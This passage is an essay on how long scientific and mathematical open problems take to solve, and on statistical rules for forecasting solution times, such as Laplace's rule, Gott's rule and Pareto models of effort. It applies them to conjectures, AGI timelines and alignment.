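| HIV vaccine | a method | identification of the virus, 1983 | open in 2026 | at least 43 years |

Peter Higgs and others proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012. No other fundamental particle has taken so long to find, according to Symmetry's *The boson that physics almost rejected* (2024). The theory did not give the particle's mass, so physicists had to search a wide range. A serious search began in 1989, when the LEP collider opened at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, according to the timeline in the University of Edinburgh's *Higgs Boson*. LEP ruled out the lower masses and then closed to make way for the Large Hadron Collider, which first circulated beams in 2008.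 The 48 years therefore included 25 before the serious search began, another 19 before the right machine was running, and four to find the particle with it.

A wait like this is mostly the time it takes to pay for and build the equipment. Some ideas about controlling AI systems more capable than people face a similar wait, because nobody can test them fully until such systems exist.

Physicists took 46 years to explain superconductivity. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911 that mercury loses its electrical resistance near absolute zero, and John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained why in 1957. Their theory depends on quantum mechanics, which physicists worked out in the mid-1920s, so nobody could have found it in roughly the first third of that time. Interpretability is a similar problem, because researchers have neural networks but lack an explanation of how they work.

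It can be hard to say when a puzzle of this kind began. *The Speed of Physics*, a physicist's informal list, dates the puzzle of why atoms are stable from 1875 to 1913. Under Maxwell's equations, an electron circling inside an atom should lose energy and spiral inwards, and Niels Bohr's quantum model of 1913 offered a reason why it doesn't. But physicists had little reason to picture electrons circling a nucleus until Ernest Rutherford proposed the nucleus in 1911. Counted from 1911, the solution took 2 years instead of 38.

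It can be just as unclear when a problem was solved. *The Speed of Physics* counts the unexpected rotation of galaxies as solved in 1965 by dark matter, but Wikipedia's *Unsolved problems in physics* lists the nature of dark matter as an open question.

Alignment is mostly a practical goal, like fusion power or an HIV vaccine. People know roughly what they want but have no method that achieves it. In 2005 the journal *Science* remarked that fusion had been 35 years away for about 50 years.

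No HIV vaccine has yet protected people in a large clinical trial, as de Miguel reported in *Developing an HIV vaccine, one small step at a time*. Gray (2026) expects the next trial of whether a vaccine works to be at least five years away. Even if it succeeds, the wait will have been at least 48 years. Other highly effective ways to prevent infection now exist, and they can lengthen the wait by making a vaccine harder to test. Researchers should offer them to everyone in a trial, which leaves fewer infections to compare.

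These solution times don't measure how much work people did, so some writers on alignment prefer to compare the problem with the work behind Apollo or steam-engine safety.

### Dating protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, so biologists wanted to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids. People usually date the solution to 2020, when AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, predicted most of the shapes in a blind test about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

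Work on predicting protein structure could be said to start at any of several dates. In 1961 Christian Anfinsen and colleagues reported that a protein they had unfolded could refold by itself, which suggested that its sequence contains all the information needed for folding. Anfinsen's Nobel lecture in 1972 made the principle famous and looked forward to predicting shapes from sequences. In 1994 researchers gave the field an agreed test by starting CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The end could also be 2024, when part of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the leaders of the AlphaFold work.

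| Start | Wait until the blind test of 2020 | Wait until the Nobel Prize of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Refolding experiment, 1961 | 59 years | 63 years |
| Anfinsen's lecture, 1972 | 48 years | 52 years |
| First CASP contest, 1994 | 26 years | 30 years |

One could also argue that AlphaFold did not solve the problem. The 2005 list in Science included the question of whether we can predict how proteins will fold. According to the list, a protein finds its shape in tens of microseconds, while a computer needed 30 years for the same task. AlphaFold predicts the final shape but not the steps that lead to it. Anyone who takes the question to be about the steps would have counted it as still open in 2020. One version of Wikipedia's entry *Open problem* still calls protein structure prediction one of the most important open problems in biochemistry, although it also mentions the Nobel Prize for it.

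The 26 years from 1994 are probably the best comparison for a problem that has a clear test. But they include a long wait for the data and methods that the solution needed. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had added to a public database over several decades, and it used advances in neural networks from outside biology. DeepMind's team worked on the problem for only about four years. A forecaster could therefore use the same history to estimate a solution time of 4, 26 or 59 years.

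### Abandoned and dissolved problems

People remember most finished cases because they ended in success. Histories of science contain far fewer of the problems that researchers gave up on or that turned out to rest on a mistake. According to *Open problem*, scientists "solved" some open problems by showing that they were not well-defined. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance they thought carried light. Einstein's theory of relativity made the ether unnecessary in 1905, and physicists stopped trying to measure this motion.

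The 101 medical discoveries show how much a list of successes can mislead. A historian who started from the five licensed treatments would find that each took less than 24 years, because the study ended then, and would miss the 96 discoveries that had produced no licensed treatment.

A survival curve does not automatically correct this. Suppose people pursue ten goals, abandon four after 10 years, achieve four after 20, and are still working on the other two.

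- A history of the successes would show that such goals take 20 years.
- A Kaplan–Meier curve that treats the abandoned goals as records that ran out has six goals left at year 20. Four of the six succeed, so it puts the chance of success by then at 67%.
- Of the ten goals people started, they had achieved 40%.

The curve is too optimistic because it assumes that the abandoned goals would have done as well as the others, but people tend to abandon goals that are going badly. Dissolved problems also make it too optimistic, because it treats them as if they could still be solved. Statisticians call such outcomes competing risks and have separate methods for them. Parts of alignment could dissolve too, if they rest on a wrong picture of how AI systems work, and an estimate of the time to solution doesn't account for that possibility.

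### Questions in philosophy

Part of alignment is deciding what an AI system should value, for instance when a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests. Philosophers have argued about such questions for more than two thousand years, so the history of philosophy may be a better guide to how long this part will take than the history of physics or medicine.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers compared progress in philosophy with progress on Hilbert's problems in mathematics. He measured progress by how far experts come to agree on the correct answers to the big questions of an earlier period. By this standard, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's 23 problems and partly solved seven. Philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*,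 and had come close on almost none.

This count is stricter than the one in *The Greatest Unsolved Problems*, which left only five of Hilbert's problems unresolved. If only clear solutions count, 13 of the 23 were still unsolved after 114 years, which raises the half-life of Hilbert's list from about 50 years to about 140.

Philosophy still did much worse. Suppose Russell's book contains ten separate problems and philosophers settle each one at a rate of 0.01 a year, Hisano and Sornette's rate for conjectures. The chance that all ten stay open for 102 years would then be about 1 in 27,000. The problems overlap, so the true chance is higher, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

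One objection is that philosophy loses credit for its successes, because questions that people learn to settle move into other subjects, such as physics and psychology. Chalmers replies that one can start counting in 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics split off later, but he thinks they settled only a small fraction of philosophy's big questions.

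Chalmers attributes the difference to method. Proofs and experiments start from premises that nearly everyone accepts, and they can establish surprising conclusions. In philosophy, an opponent can usually reject one of the premises without giving up much, so an argument tends to make the old disagreement more sophisticated rather than settle it.

If that is right, hiring more philosophers may not shorten the wait by much. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes another obstacle. Philosophers are reluctant to take one another's findings for granted, which makes it hard to combine answers to small questions into an answer to a large one. Mathematicians, by contrast, can use a theorem as soon as someone has proved it.

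Stoljar is more optimistic, arguing in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?* that philosophers have solved many of their old problems and mistake the problems that replaced them for the originals. René Descartes, for example, assumed that matter is nothing more than extension in space, and argued from this that the mind can't be material. Later philosophers and scientists rejected the assumption, so the argument failed. People still debate how mind and matter are related, but Stoljar considers that a successor problem. If having a successor problem meant that there had been no progress, no field would ever make progress. The 1957 theory of superconductivity is still a solution, although it doesn't explain the high-temperature superconductors that physicists discovered in 1986.

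Chalmers accepts that philosophers have settled many smaller questions and ruled out particular views, so this is a good reply to people who think philosophy never makes progress, but not to him. AI developers have to deal with the version of the question that is open now, and a solution to Descartes's version doesn't help them much.

A developer may not need a complete theory of ethics, though. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, in which 26% favoured deontology (based on duties), 24% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 18% virtue ethics (based on good character). Yet 68% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 8% would not. Developers could train a system on cases like this, where philosophers mostly agree despite favouring different theories. The disagreements would matter more in situations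 that nobody had considered in advance, which a system more capable than people would probably encounter more often.

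## Rules for forecasting when an open problem will be solved

To forecast when a problem will be solved, people need a rule that turns its age, or the record of similar problems, into a probability. For a conjecture that has been open for 50 years, for example, the rule would give the probability that mathematicians will solve it in the next ten.

| Rule | What it assumes | Chance within ten years |
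|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, rate of 0.01 a year | The conjecture's age makes no difference | 9.5% |
| Memoryless, half-life of 117 years | The conjecture's age makes no difference | 5.8% |
| Laplace's rule, one trial a year | At the start, every yearly chance of success from 0 to 100% was equally probable | 16.4% |
| Time-invariant Laplace rule | The same, with trials so short that their length stops mattering | 16.7% |
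| Age-based rule | We are looking at the conjecture at a random moment in its life | 16.7% |
| First-trial probability of 1/300 | The first year had a 1 in 300 chance, and each failure lowers the estimate | 2.8% |
| Log-uniform difficulty | Each doubling of work was equally likely to bring the solution, up to a limit of 5,000 years at a steady pace | 4.0% |

The rules' answers range from about 3% to 17%, although they all use the same fact about this conjecture, that nobody solved it in 50 years. The two memoryless rates come from the studies of famous conjectures by Hisano and Sornette and by Bergal. The other rules need less data, or none, and rely on assumptions instead.

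### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally probable before the first trial. After *S* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is then (*S* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the observed success rate with one extra success and one extra failure added to the count.

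An open problem has no successes, so the chance for the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year is a trial, our conjecture has a 1 in 52 chance next year. If that year fails, the chance for the year after is 1 in 53, and so on. The chance that all ten years fail is

51/52 × 52/53 × … × 60/61 = 51/61

because the numbers in between cancel. The chance of a solution is the remaining 10/61, or 16.4%.

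The forecast also depends on the length of a trial, which need not be a year. If a trial lasts a decade, five trials have failed and the chance of a solution in the next decade is 1/7, or 14.3%. If a trial lasts a month, the chance is 16.6%. These answers are close because 50 years of failure outweigh most of the forecaster's initial assumptions. They differ more when the record is short. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of one in the next ten is 33% if a trial is a decade and 48% if it is a year.

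The two calculations differ because they start from different assumptions. A forecaster who uses decades assumes, before any observations, a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade. One who uses years assumes a 50% chance in the first year, which implies a 91% chance in the first decade.

Sevilla and Erdil correct this by making the trials shorter and shorter. Suppose *T* years have passed without a success, and we want the chance of no success in the next *t* years.

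1. Divide the *T* years into *n* equal trials. The next *t* years then contain *nt*/*T* trials.
2. By the same cancelling as before, Laplace's rule gives a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1 + *nt*/*T*) that all of them fail.
3. Divide the top and bottom by *n*, which gives (1 + 1/*n*)/(1 + 1/*n* + *t*/*T*).
4. As *n* grows, 1/*n* shrinks to nothing and leaves 1/(1 + *t*/*T*).

The formula depends only on the ratio of *t* to *T*, so it gives the same answer in months as in years. For our conjecture, the chance of no solution is 1/(1 + 10/50), or 83%, and the chance of a solution is 17%. Sempere plans to test this kind of age-only rule on a fixed list of conjectures.

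The corrected rule still includes an imaginary success. Sevilla and Erdil first tried a starting assumption that treats all units of time alike, without an imaginary success, but that assumption gives no usable answer for something that has never happened. Adding an imaginary success solves this by making very low rates improbable. They warn that the rule is therefore a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait and little time has passed. For example, the rule gives a one-year-old conjecture a 91% chance of being solved within ten years, which is far too high for most conjectures that become famous.

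### Why the estimated rate falls with age

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial. Its estimate of that chance for our conjecture still falls from 1/52 to 1/53 after one more failure, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

The same thing happens in a group of conjectures that differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a solution rate of 0.05 a year, the other half have a rate of 0.005, and neither rate changes. Mathematicians solve most of the easy ones early, so those still open are increasingly the hard ones.

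| Age of the conjectures | Easy ones among those still open | Average solution rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 0.028 |
| 50 years | 10% | 0.009 |
| 100 years | 1% | 0.005 |

Someone who could not tell the two kinds of conjecture apart would see the group's solution rate fall by 80% over a century, even though each conjecture's chance of being solved in a given year stays the same for as long as it is open.

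Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, works out the case of a whole range of rates. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. If every rate from 0 up to a maximum *K* is equally probable, the chance that a problem is still open after *t* years is the average of all the exponential curves:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*)

When *Kt* is large, e^(−*Kt*) is close to zero and the curve is close to 1/(*Kt*), a power law. The solution rate is then about 1/*t* a year, as in the time-invariant Laplace rule. If *K* is 0.02, the average rate starts at 0.01 a year, and a new conjecture has a 9.4% chance of being solved within the next ten years. That chance falls to 7.9% for a conjecture that has been open for 50 years and to 4.4% for one that has been open for 200.

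This depends on some problems having almost no chance of being solved in a given year. If every conjecture had at least a 0.5% chance each year, the average chance could never fall below that, and for the oldest conjectures it would barely change with age.

Conjectures almost certainly differ in their rates. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which selects open Erdős problems as a test for AI, notes that the problems in the full database vary hugely in difficulty and in how much people have already worked on them. A single memoryless rate for a mixed list is therefore an approximation, and it should be too low for young conjectures and too high for old ones. Hisano and Sornette had too little data to show how large the error is.

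### The conflict between age and a constant rate

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula as Sevilla and Erdil without assuming anything about solution rates. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long as it already has. In general, something of age *T* lasts at least another *t* years with probability *T*/(*T* + *t*). Lipton and Regan's *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* dates the P versus NP problem to 1956, so in 2019 the argument gave a 50% chance that the solution would come between 2040 and 2208.

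Lipton and Regan noticed that this conflicts with a memoryless rate of 1% a year once a conjecture is older than about 87 years. The age-based rule gives anything a 75% chance of lasting at least another third of its present age, or 29 years for an 87-year-old conjecture. With a 1% chance of a solution each year, the chance of staying open that long is 0.99^29, or 74.7%. For older conjectures, a third of the age is a longer time, so this chance falls further below 75%.

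The figure of 87 years depends on the choice of 75%. At 50%, the conflict would begin at 69 years. The yearly rates, 0.01 and 1/*T*, are equal when the conjecture is 100 years old. The rules also disagree about younger conjectures, for which the age-based rule gives a higher chance of a solution.

| Age of the conjecture | Chance within ten years, rate of 0.01 | Chance within ten years, age-based rule |
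|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 9.5% | 33% |
| 50 years | 9.5% | 17% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 200 years | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 358 years (Fermat's Last Theorem) | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Lipton and Regan mistook 0.02 for a solution rate, which makes the conflict look larger. Using that figure, they give a 100-year-old conjecture a 36% chance of lasting another 50 years, compared with 67% under the age-based rule. With a rate of 0.01, the chance is 61%, which is not far from 67%.

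The weak point of Gott's argument is its assumption that we encounter a problem at a random moment between its statement and its solution. Regan first heard of P versus NP in 1979, eight years after it was precisely stated in 1971. If that moment was random, he should have been 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of its statement, but that moment wasn't random, because he worked in the field.

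The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more general objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008). He argues that one particular thing whose age we know need not have an even chance of doubling that age, although he accepts that in a large collection of things in progress, about half are in the first half of their lives. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and offered Gott bets of $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that each of the six dogs over ten years old would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined, replying that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole sample. Caves checked in 2008 and found that he would have won all six bets.

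Ord reconciles the two positions. If every year we estimate that a thing will last as long again as it already has, half of the estimates over its life will be too high and half too low, whatever the survival curve. But they may all be far off, as they are for dogs and people.

When the age is known, Caves's method is to take the survival curve for things of that kind and divide the share that reach the later age by the share that reach the present one. For our conjecture, we need the share still open at 60 years divided by the share still open at 50. The four curves that Hisano and Sornette fitted to their data give these chances of a solution in between:

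- 9.5% for the exponential
- 10% for the lognormal
- 19% for the inverse Gaussian
- 7% for the Burr curve

For a new conjecture, the same four curves gave chances of a solution in the first decade ranging from practically zero to 44%. The choice of curve therefore matters much less for a conjecture that has already been open for 50 years. Caves recommends Gott's rule only for things with no identifiable time scale, and it isn't obvious whether conjectures have one.

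Tracking a list of conjectures fixed in advance could show which rule is more accurate. Suppose the list contained 100 conjectures that were 50 years old and 100 that were 200 years old. At a constant rate of 0.01 per year, mathematicians would solve about ten in each group over the next ten years. Under the age-based rule, they would solve about 17 of the younger ones and five of the older ones, a difference that chance would seldom produce. Comparing both groups over the same decade also removes the effect of having more mathematicians, or better tools, than in the past.

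The best rule may lie between these two. Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), describes a family of curves with a parameter β. When β is 1, the rate is constant, and when β is 0, it is Gott's 1/*T*. Values in between give a rate that falls with age but still depends on a time scale. A researcher with enough data could estimate β instead of choosing between the two rules.

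Even a clear fall in the rate could have different causes. Mathematicians may run out of ideas for each conjecture, or the easy conjectures may be solved first, leaving the harder ones on the list. Ord points out that telling these apart would require examining individual cases closely or repeating the experiment on the same case. Mathematicians can't repeat the experiment, because a conjecture can be solved for the first time only once.

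### A lower chance at the start

With yearly trials, Laplace's rule gives any project a 50% chance of success in its first year. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shows how much this starting chance affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson counts 64 years of failure from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, to the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it would also have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of success within ten years.

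Ambitious research rarely succeeds that quickly, so Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. If this probability is 1/*N*, the estimated chance of success in the next year after *n* failed years is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). Here *v*, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1. With *v* = 1, the chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years is 50%.

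When *v* is 1, lowering the first-trial probability has the same effect as making the problem older. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for our 50-year-old conjecture is the same as the time-invariant Laplace rule's forecast for a conjecture that has been open for 349 years. The chance of a solution in the next ten years is 10/359, or 2.8%.

Davidson favours a first-trial probability of between 1/1000 and 1/100 a year for AGI, with a central estimate of 1/300. The same range would give our conjecture a chance of between 0.9% and 6.3%. At the lower end, 50 years of failure only lower the estimate from 1/1000 to 1/1050. The low forecast therefore comes almost entirely from the first-trial probability, and is only as good as the reasons for choosing it. Davidson drew those reasons from four reference classes.

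| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build | above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | most informative |
| High-impact technology that a serious field was trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | weakly informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
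| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

Davidson thinks the data on conjectures are the best of the four, but doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The 1/170 figure is the yearly solution rate implied by AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years.

AI Impacts' solution rate is an average over conjectures of all ages, but Davidson's first-trial probability applies only to the first year, after which his formula lowers the estimate. Starting from 1/170, the formula gives a half-life of 169 years, compared with 117 years in AI Impacts' data. To match the 117 years, Davidson would have had to start from 1/118, which would raise this reference class's estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 6.4% to 8.1%.

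The correction makes little difference to the report's conclusions. Both 1/170 and 1/118 lie within Davidson's range, and Davidson combined the four classes by judgement, giving conjectures the least weight. A forecaster who relied mainly on conjectures would need to make the correction.

Davidson estimates about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when the first-trial probability is 1/300. The overall estimate is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%, because it also includes versions that count researchers and computing power instead of years. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems have come to the goal. These figures were meant as a starting point, and by 2026 forecasters have a great deal of direct evidence to add.

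### Counting work instead of years

Rules based on a problem's age have a serious weakness, because a year in which nobody works on a problem is almost no evidence of its difficulty. Fifty such years should not count as 50 failed attempts to solve it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" in the online database of Erdős problems in practice means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one, which doesn't show that anyone tried to solve the problem.

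In Owen Cotton-Barratt's model, from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), each problem has a threshold *D*, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Since nobody knows *D* in advance, the forecaster spreads probability over its possible values. For the problems Cotton-Barratt has in mind, the forecaster should put no more than about 30% of the probability between any amount and ten times that amount.

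The simplest way to do this is a log-uniform distribution, in which every doubling of the work between a lowest plausible value *x* and a highest plausible value *y* is equally likely to contain the threshold. The chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is then

ln(*z*/*x*)/ln(*y*/*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 10 and 10,240 person-years. That range contains ten doublings, so each has a 10% chance at the start. If the first four doublings bring no solution, six remain, and the next one has a 1 in 6 chance. After nine failures the last doubling is certain to succeed, because the model allows nothing beyond the upper limit.

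A Pareto distribution has no upper limit. After *z* units of work without success, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is α/*z*, where α sets how long the tail is. Each doubling of the total work has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), no matter how many doublings have already failed. If α is 1 and people work at a steady pace, this reduces to the age-based rule.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) had already used a Pareto distribution in *Predicting AGI* to forecast when researchers would see a clear path to AGI. According to *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, they concluded that such a distribution favours short-term strategies more than a less skewed one with the same median. For our conjecture, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 puts the median solution date 50 years from now but still gives a 17% chance of a solution in the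 next ten years. A bell curve centred on the same date, with a standard deviation of 20 years, gives about 2%.

Cotton-Barratt describes several cases in which these models fail. A large routine task that people know they have to finish sets a minimum on the effort required, and a slow method that is sure to work sets a maximum. People can also often see that they are nowhere near a solution. Another $100 won't produce fusion power today, although a Pareto distribution gives it some chance. Both models also assume that the problem is solvable. If there is an 80% chance that it is, the forecaster has to multiply the chance of success by 0.8.

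### From a yearly rate to a chance per doubling

Cotton-Barratt found it hard to choose α from first principles and suggested estimating it from solved problems. The conjecture data seem to make this possible. If mathematicians solve a constant percentage of open conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows exponentially, then each doubling of the total work takes the same number of years and gives an open conjecture the same chance of being solved.

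Let *h* be the yearly solution rate and *g* the yearly growth rate of effort.

1. With a constant solution rate, the chance that a conjecture is still open after *t* years is e^(−*ht*).
2. If effort has always grown at the rate *g*, the total work done so far has grown at the same rate. It is *E* = *E*₀e^(*gt*), where *E*₀ is the total when someone posed the conjecture.
3. Solving for the time gives *t* = ln(*E*/*E*₀)/*g*.
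4. Putting this into the first step gives a chance of (*E*/*E*₀)^(−*h*/*g*) that the conjecture is still open.

This is a Pareto distribution with α equal to *h*/*g*. If the solution rate *h* is 0.01 per year and the growth rate *g* is 0.02 per year, α is 0.5. Each doubling of the work then multiplies the chance that the conjecture is still open by 2^(−0.5), or 0.71, so a conjecture that is open when a doubling begins has a 29% chance of being solved by the end of it. At 2% growth, a doubling takes about 35 years.

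The growth rate is the least certain part of this. The 2% is the growth in new conjectures, and the number of mathematicians probably grew faster than world population, which grew at 1.8%. Davidson uses 4.3% for a typical research field, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014.

| Growth in effort per year | Chance per doubling, solution rate of 0.01 | Chance per doubling, half-life of 117 years |
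|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 32% | 20% |
| 2.0% | 29% | 19% |
| 4.3% | 15% | 9% |

The total *E* also includes all the work the field did before anyone posed the conjecture. If we count only the work since then, our 50-year-old conjecture has a 22% chance of being solved during the next doubling instead of 29%. The two figures converge as the conjecture gets older.

An α of 0.5 means a 68% chance of success for every tenfold increase in work, much more than the 30% that Cotton-Barratt allows for a problem whose difficulty is really unknown. Using 30% as the chance for each tenfold increase would give an α of about 0.15 and a chance of only 10% per doubling.

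We can also use the model to estimate what extra effort would achieve. At 2% growth, the field's work this year equals 2% of everything it has done so far. If effort stays at today's level for ten years, the total rises by 20% and our conjecture has an 8.7% chance of being solved. With ten times as much effort in each of those years, perhaps because AI does most of it, the total triples and the chance rises to 42%.

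### Whether effort on one problem grows with the field

All of this assumes that work on a single conjecture grows as fast as the whole field. But if the number of open conjectures grows in proportion to the number of mathematicians, as Hisano and Sornette suppose, the average conjecture gets about the same amount of work every year.

If effort is steady, a constant yearly rate means that every person-year has the same chance of success, so the chance per doubling of effort rises the longer a problem has been open. Doubling the work on a conjecture that has been open for ten years gives a 9.5% chance of a solution, while doubling it on one open for 50 years gives 39%. Ten times as much effort over the next ten years would give our conjecture a 63% chance instead of 42%. The same solution rate can therefore support either model, depending on how mathematicians divided their attention.

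Research on whether ideas are getting harder to find is only indirectly relevant. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to make up for it. If the effort on each conjecture also doubled every 13 years while its solution rate stayed at 0.01 a year, each doubling would have only a 12% chance of success. But Bloom and colleagues studied areas where growth depends on a stream of new ideas, each of which may be harder to find than the last, whereas a conjecture remains the same problem. Their result suggests that later researchers face harder problems, which is different from diminishing returns to work on one problem.

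Davidson uses an economic model by Charles Jones to justify giving each 1% increase in total research work the same chance of producing AGI. In the model, technology improves at a rate of δ*LA*^φ, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ and φ are constants. When φ is less than 1, the level of technology is eventually proportional to a power of total researcher-years, so each 1% of extra work raises it by the same percentage. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same chance of producing AGI, which he admits is not a trivial claim. Counting work this way raises his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, because he estimates that AI research grows about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for a typical field.

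Waiting times provide a more direct test for mathematics. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960. They found no significant trend in the time to proof, even though the number of scientific publications grew exponentially. The median wait in their list is about 23 years for proofs up to 1996 and 41 years for later ones.

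If each conjecture had received more work every year, and that work had been as productive as before, the waits should have become shorter. Either the work per conjecture hardly grew, or the extra work achieved less. The list isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a researcher could start to separate them by counting the papers published on each conjecture every year. The list is also a biased sample of waits, because it leaves out open and disproved conjectures.

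## How the forecasts compare with what was solved

Two published forecasts estimated the chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. Arbesman and Courtland put it at roughly 50%. Hisano and Sornette called that "rather optimistic" and put it at 41%. The problem was still open in late November 2026, according to a Yam News report that month on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

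Hisano and Sornette write that they combined their solution rate of 0.01 a year with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but the rate alone gives the same 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. The problem was stated precisely in 1971, 53 years earlier, and 1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) is about 0.41.

But 41% is the chance for a brand-new conjecture, and P versus NP had already been open for 41 years when the data were collected in January 2012. If 100 conjectures were posed in 1971, each with a solution rate of 0.01 a year, mathematicians would solve about 34 of them by 2012 and another seven or eight by 2024. The 41% includes both groups. A forecaster in 2012 knew that P versus NP was among the 66 still open, so its chance of being solved by 2024 was about 7.5 out of 66, or 11%. The formula gives the same answer for those 12 years, since 1 − e^(−0.12) is 11%.

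Statisticians call this correction conditioning, which means taking into account what is already known, here that nobody had solved the problem by 2012. Leaving it out matters most for old problems. Without it, the forecast would have given the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, an 81% chance of being solved by 2024.

Arbesman and Courtland probably made this mistake too, since they based their forecasts on the share of past problems solved within a given time. If half of all problems are solved within 53 years and the solution rate is constant, a problem still open in 2010 had only a 17% chance of being solved in the 14 years to 2024.

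The miss is weak evidence about either model, because the two forecasts gave the problem a 50% and a 59% chance of staying open. Someone who found them equally credible beforehand should now favour Hisano and Sornette's by 54% to 46%. The result is just as little help in choosing between the corrected forecasts. The constant rate gave an 89% chance that the problem would stay open from 2012 to 2024, and the age-based rule gave 77%.

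### Sempere's test of Laplace's rule

Testing a rule properly takes many forecasts at once. In November 2022, Sempere applied the yearly version of Laplace's rule to the fixed list of 206 open conjectures. Sempere's code, posted on GitHub under the name NunoSempere, simulates 10,000 possible outcomes for the whole list. The 90% intervals below are from Sempere's blog, Measure is unceasing. The last two rows show what the two constant rates predict for a list of the same length.

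| Solutions among 206 conjectures | By November 2025 | By November 2027 | By November 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, average | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Laplace's rule, 90% interval | 6 to 16 | 11 to 24 | 23 to 40 |
| Constant rate of 0.01 a year | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Half-life of 117 years | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Six solutions after three years would fit Laplace's rule and both constant rates. After ten years, the rule predicts more than two and a half times as many solutions as the 117-year half-life does, so the test gets more informative with time.

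Sempere also said in advance that if the number of solutions fell outside the 99% interval, Sempere would become more sceptical of using Laplace's rule in arbitrary domains and would try a modified version. One option is to add imaginary failures to every conjecture's record until the rule matches the three-year count, then test the adjusted rule on the five-year and ten-year counts.

The three-year forecast period ended in November 2025, but in August 2026 the post still had no count of solved problems. At least four problems that were open in November 2022 have since been completely solved: the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. This count includes only famous results that AI produced or helped produce, and it assumes that all four problems are on Sempere's list. Each has its own Wikipedia article, which was one of Sempere's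 usual conditions. The full number is probably higher, because mathematicians have also solved problems without AI.

All four solutions were completed in 2026, so none counts towards the three-year forecast. This makes the list more useful, because the first three years mostly cover mathematics done before AI could solve famous problems, while the next two include the AI results. Laplace's rule predicts about 11 solutions in the first period and six or seven in the second. Someone who checked all 206 conjectures could compare the two periods using a list that nobody chose with AI in mind.

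### Famous problems that AI solved

In 2025 AI mostly helped with less prominent problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT on a question Yurii Nesterov posed in 1983, about whether an optimisation method always settles on the best answer. ChatGPT kept giving incorrect proofs, but Ryu saved the correct steps and put them into the next prompt. Solving a simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full proof took a few more days. The question had been open for 42 years, but Ryu could name only ten people who would very much appreciate a solution.

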